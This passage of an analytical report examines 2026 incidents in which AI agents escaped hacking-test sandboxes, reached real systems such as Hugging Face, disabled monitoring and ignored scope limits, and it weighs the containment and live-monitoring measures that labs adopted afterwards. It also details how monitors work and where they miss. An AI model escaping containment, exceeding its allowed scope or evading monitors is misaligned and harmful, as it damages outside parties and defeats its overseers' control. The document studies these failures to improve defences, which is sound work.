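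Anthropic's scaling policy has better terms for outside reviewers in some respects. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation, and they may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of the independent trust that helps oversee the company, and they review its Risk Report, not its raw logs. The policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that has dramatically accelerated AI research or could replace Anthropic's researchers, and the report's public version leaves out important information. The trust can request a review at other times, but an incident during a test doesn't trigger one.

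In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. They would be present before anything went wrong, so they could notice a problem like the alert of 27 June while a test was still running, though they might also come to share the company's assumptions. Anthropic has already begun to work with some voluntarily, but without a law it could end the arrangement.

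In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes whether or not the airline invites it, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The people involved therefore have less to fear from helping it find the cause. AI developers have no such protection. In his suit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. This may make other companies more reluctant to publish such findings.

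## How testing has been made safer, and what that costs

The argument's last premise is that containment can fail. It failed repeatedly in 2026, but often from causes that testers could easily have fixed. If testers can prevent most failures and still learn what they need to, the danger comes more from how they run their tests than from testing itself.

### Three ways containment failed

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents broke through it by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service, which they could reach from inside. In Irregular's environments, somebody had left a barrier open by mistake, while at AISI the testers had removed the barrier on purpose.

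Mistakes are the most common cause in the documented cases. They caused all four of Anthropic's incidents and an OpenAI model's attack on a real website during one of Irregular's tests. A configuration error also gave a Meta model access to real systems, according to 杨's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*. But the broken barrier led to the most serious attack.

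A barrier left open by mistake is the easiest failure to prevent, because testers can check for a connection before the test starts. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so a single error there was enough to leave the barrier open. Testers can also restore a barrier that was removed on purpose, though this may make the test less realistic.

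A broken barrier is harder to prevent, because no checklist can rule out an unknown flaw. OpenAI could still have avoided some of the risk. Its sandbox depended on a shared service that had its own internet access, and staff had a clear warning two weeks before the attack. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August said agents had left their test environments before, but were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to detect an escape as it happened.

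### What changed after July

Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows internally.

Hacking tests now run without internet access by default, and the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Because this test is itself risky, Anthropic wants people to supervise it closely, ideally inside a second sandbox.

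Partners must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, and every prompt must state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but a false claim may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. During the run, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should alert a person and end the run if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic's own classifier blocks an attempted escape before the action runs.

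OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For its Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

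This rule reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when staff let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert. An hour's delay would have been short compared with the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from one machine to several clusters. But an hour could be too long for other attacks. When Mythos 5 published malicious software, 15 systems installed it in less than an hour. A monitor might have caught the model during its hundreds of preparatory actions, but once the software was public, only a very fast response could have prevented the harm. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

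According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI has also added a second, independent layer of network isolation for high-risk work and removed the package service from the part of its research infrastructure where the agents ran. It is building tools to let staff stop a whole class of evaluations at once.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluations. Its staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in hacking tests. AISI also committed to monitoring designed to flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test, and to checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

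The table gives a rough judgement of whether each measure would have helped in the three main cases.

| Measure | Barrier broken (OpenAI) | Barrier left open (Anthropic) | Barrier removed (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking isolation before the test | Only if the check had found the unknown flaws | Yes | No; AISI intended the connection |
| Internet access only with a reason | No; agents had no direct access | No; Anthropic thought access was off | Yes, if it led to a narrower connection |
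| Solvable tasks | Probably a lot | Partly; two targets became unreachable during the run | Partly; some agents misbehaved on solvable tasks |
| Scope stated as an instruction | Little; agents ignored the limits they had | Probably for Opus 4.7, less for Mythos 5 | Some |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Live monitoring could have helped in all three cases, but monitors can miss incidents. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5. Instructions are even less reliable, since Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder about scope within a few turns of receiving it. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It tells testers to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse emergency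 shutdowns.

### Testing in stages

Staged testing begins with weaker checkpoints, few runs and tight isolation. Testers move on to stronger models, longer runs or more network access only if the earlier results are acceptable. This resembles the provisional containment that biologists use for a new pathogen. OpenAI applied the idea to training in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

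As an invented example, suppose each run has an independent 1% chance of an incident, and the testers want to do 11,110 runs. If they launch them all at once, they should expect about 111 incidents. If they instead do 10 runs, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, and stop after any stage with an incident, they should expect about four. Most of those would come from the third stage, which they would reach about a third of the time.

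The benefit of testing in stages depends on finding each incident before the next stage begins. Anthropic took seven months to find its earliest incident, and a staged test would have ended by then. Small stages are also likely to miss rare problems. If the chance of an incident were 1 in 100,000 per run, the first 1,110 runs would have about a 1% chance of producing one.

Some dangers appear only at scale. Testing ten isolated agents for an hour would probably not have produced the message board at OpenAI, which grew as large numbers of agents worked for days and found each other's notes. Testers would therefore need to increase the number of agents and the length of runs separately, and watch for new behaviour at each step. Testing a weaker checkpoint may also give false reassurance about a later one, as tests of the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's Cooling Tower range could have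 done.

In November 2026, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls the commitment an experiment and a "first small step" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The delay is meant to slow AI's contribution to its own development, not to make hacking tests safer, but it gives testers some time with a model before the model helps to build its successors.

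Two weeks is short for a full evaluation, though much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic gave Mythos Preview before wider internal use. That review missed the most concerning behaviour. Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. Over the six further model generations he uses in his argument, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Anthropic's proposals a step in the right direction but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

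The wait is also weaker than staged testing because the passage Häggström quotes sets a number of days but doesn't require any particular test result before the wait can end. A model could go on to capabilities research on the fifteenth day while testers were still investigating an alarming result, unless some other rule prevented it.

### What a sealed test misses

AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. Without it, a model may fail in a test at an attack it could carry out in the real world, and the developer may choose safeguards that are too weak.

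Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, thinks some models may need access to real online environments, including the internet, under controlled conditions. He told 杨 that testers have a responsibility to find out what models can really do, in conditions as close as possible to the threat they want to assess. Irregular's business is running such tests, and its configuration mistakes contributed to several of the incidents, but neither fact makes his argument wrong. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, was more wary. He pointed out that models were already being tested on the internet, deliberately or not, and that the damage had been done.

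There is little evidence on how much a sealed test understates a model's ability. Browsing hardly helped gpt-oss with hacking, but that model was much weaker than those of 2026. The internet did help the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they found working credentials there that strangers had exposed. A safer way to test how well a model finds such credentials would be to plant fake ones on a simulated website.

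However, a model that often works in simulated copies of the internet may become more likely to mistake the real internet for a copy, as Anthropic's research model did.

Testers could also keep the sandbox sealed and allow for the lack of internet access when they interpret the score. Suppose a developer uses stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 40% of a set of tasks, and a new model solves 35% offline but would solve 45% online. The model would need the stronger safeguards but miss the threshold in a sealed test. If the developer lowered the threshold to 30% for sealed tests, it would make the right decision without giving the model internet access. Testers could estimate how far to lower the threshold by running an older, weaker model both ways under close supervision, but a more capable model might gain more from the internet.

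A limited connection is a compromise between a sealed sandbox and an open one. Anthropic will consider internet access for a test of an unreleased model if both the company and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope runs. OpenAI allows its high-risk research to use only a service that provides stored web content, and only where the work needs it. But the package service that agents exploited in July was also a limited exception, so each exception needs as much scrutiny as the sandbox around it.

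Sealing the sandbox is likely to hide the most about a model when the attack depends on the internet, such as one that starts with a search for leaked passwords or a message to a stranger. A real connection also puts the most people at risk in these tests.

### Computing time, delays and small evaluators

OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing a workload needs by roughly 20%, though this varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed computing budget, a tester who could run 100 unmonitored attempts at a task could run about 83 monitored ones. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would fall from 87% to 81%. The tester would lose a little information but gain a chance to stop an attack.

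Delays are a greater burden on the developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused part of its development over safety before its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and it had also found that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In mid-August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of its research workloads to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the harm to research that might make later tests safer.

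Large companies can spare the staff and money for such work. Anthropic had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work even before it discovered its incidents. AISI needed about nine weeks, several of its teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to resume most of its testing. A small non-profit may not have the staff or money for this.

Much of the cost is the same however many tests an evaluator runs. If a secure set-up cost $200,000 a year, an organisation that ran 50 tests a year would pay $4,000 per test, while one that ran two would pay $100,000. The new checks also take up scarce access time, because the model has to probe the sandbox before the evaluation can start. An evaluator who has a model for five days and spends two on these checks has three left for the evaluation.

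Stricter terms also give developers more power over who tests their models. A developer could turn away a critical evaluator by citing security, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A developer could reduce the burden on small evaluators by letting them use a secure environment that it runs, but they would then depend on the company for their tools and records. A shared facility run by a government or an independent body would avoid some of that dependence, but someone would have to fund it.

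### Can containment keep up?

The published incident rates all come from tests run before these changes, so outsiders can't yet tell how well the changes work. A few months without an incident would not prove much. Anthropic's original rate was six affected runs in 141,006. A tester would need about 70,000 independent runs without an incident to be 95% confident that this rate had fallen at all, and about 700,000 to be confident that it had fallen tenfold. AISI's rate was much higher, so 36 runs of the same kind without an incident would be enough to show some improvement.

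Early results are mixed. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken out of the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. The set-up mistake in AISI's Zero Energy test came after AISI had resumed testing. It affected only the simulated network, but it shows that configuration errors remain likely even at an organisation that has just worked for weeks on its security.

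Older cases have also kept surfacing. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It found nothing else as severe as the attack. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security firm SentinelOne, told 杨 that there may be victims nobody knows about yet.

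In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra called an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argued that a company can strengthen its sandbox, but its agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives they will search just as hard for holes.

Her argument is strongest for barriers that a model has to break, given how quickly OpenAI's models mastered Zero Energy. It applies less to barriers that people leave open or remove, because checking a connection, or deciding not to have one, doesn't get harder for testers as models become more capable.

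Defenders can also use the new models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their models attack their own sandboxes to find flaws that a test would otherwise expose. This helps defences improve as models get better at attacking, but defenders have to find every serious flaw, while an agent needs only one usable route. The defenders' best advantage is that they design the environment, so they can remove shared services and connections instead of trying to make each one perfect.

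Cotra wants developers to change the motives as well, so that models no longer try to cheat on tests. AISI holds that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to probe it. The two approaches protect against different failures. A well-behaved model might do no harm even if somebody left a connection open, while a strong sandbox might hold a model that had only pretended to behave well.

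Cotra also called for minimum standards that apply to every company, since a careful developer otherwise takes on burdens that its competitors can avoid. Irregular is working with others in the security industry on new testing standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk and that dangers now emerge during development. The institute plans to help the industry agree on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.
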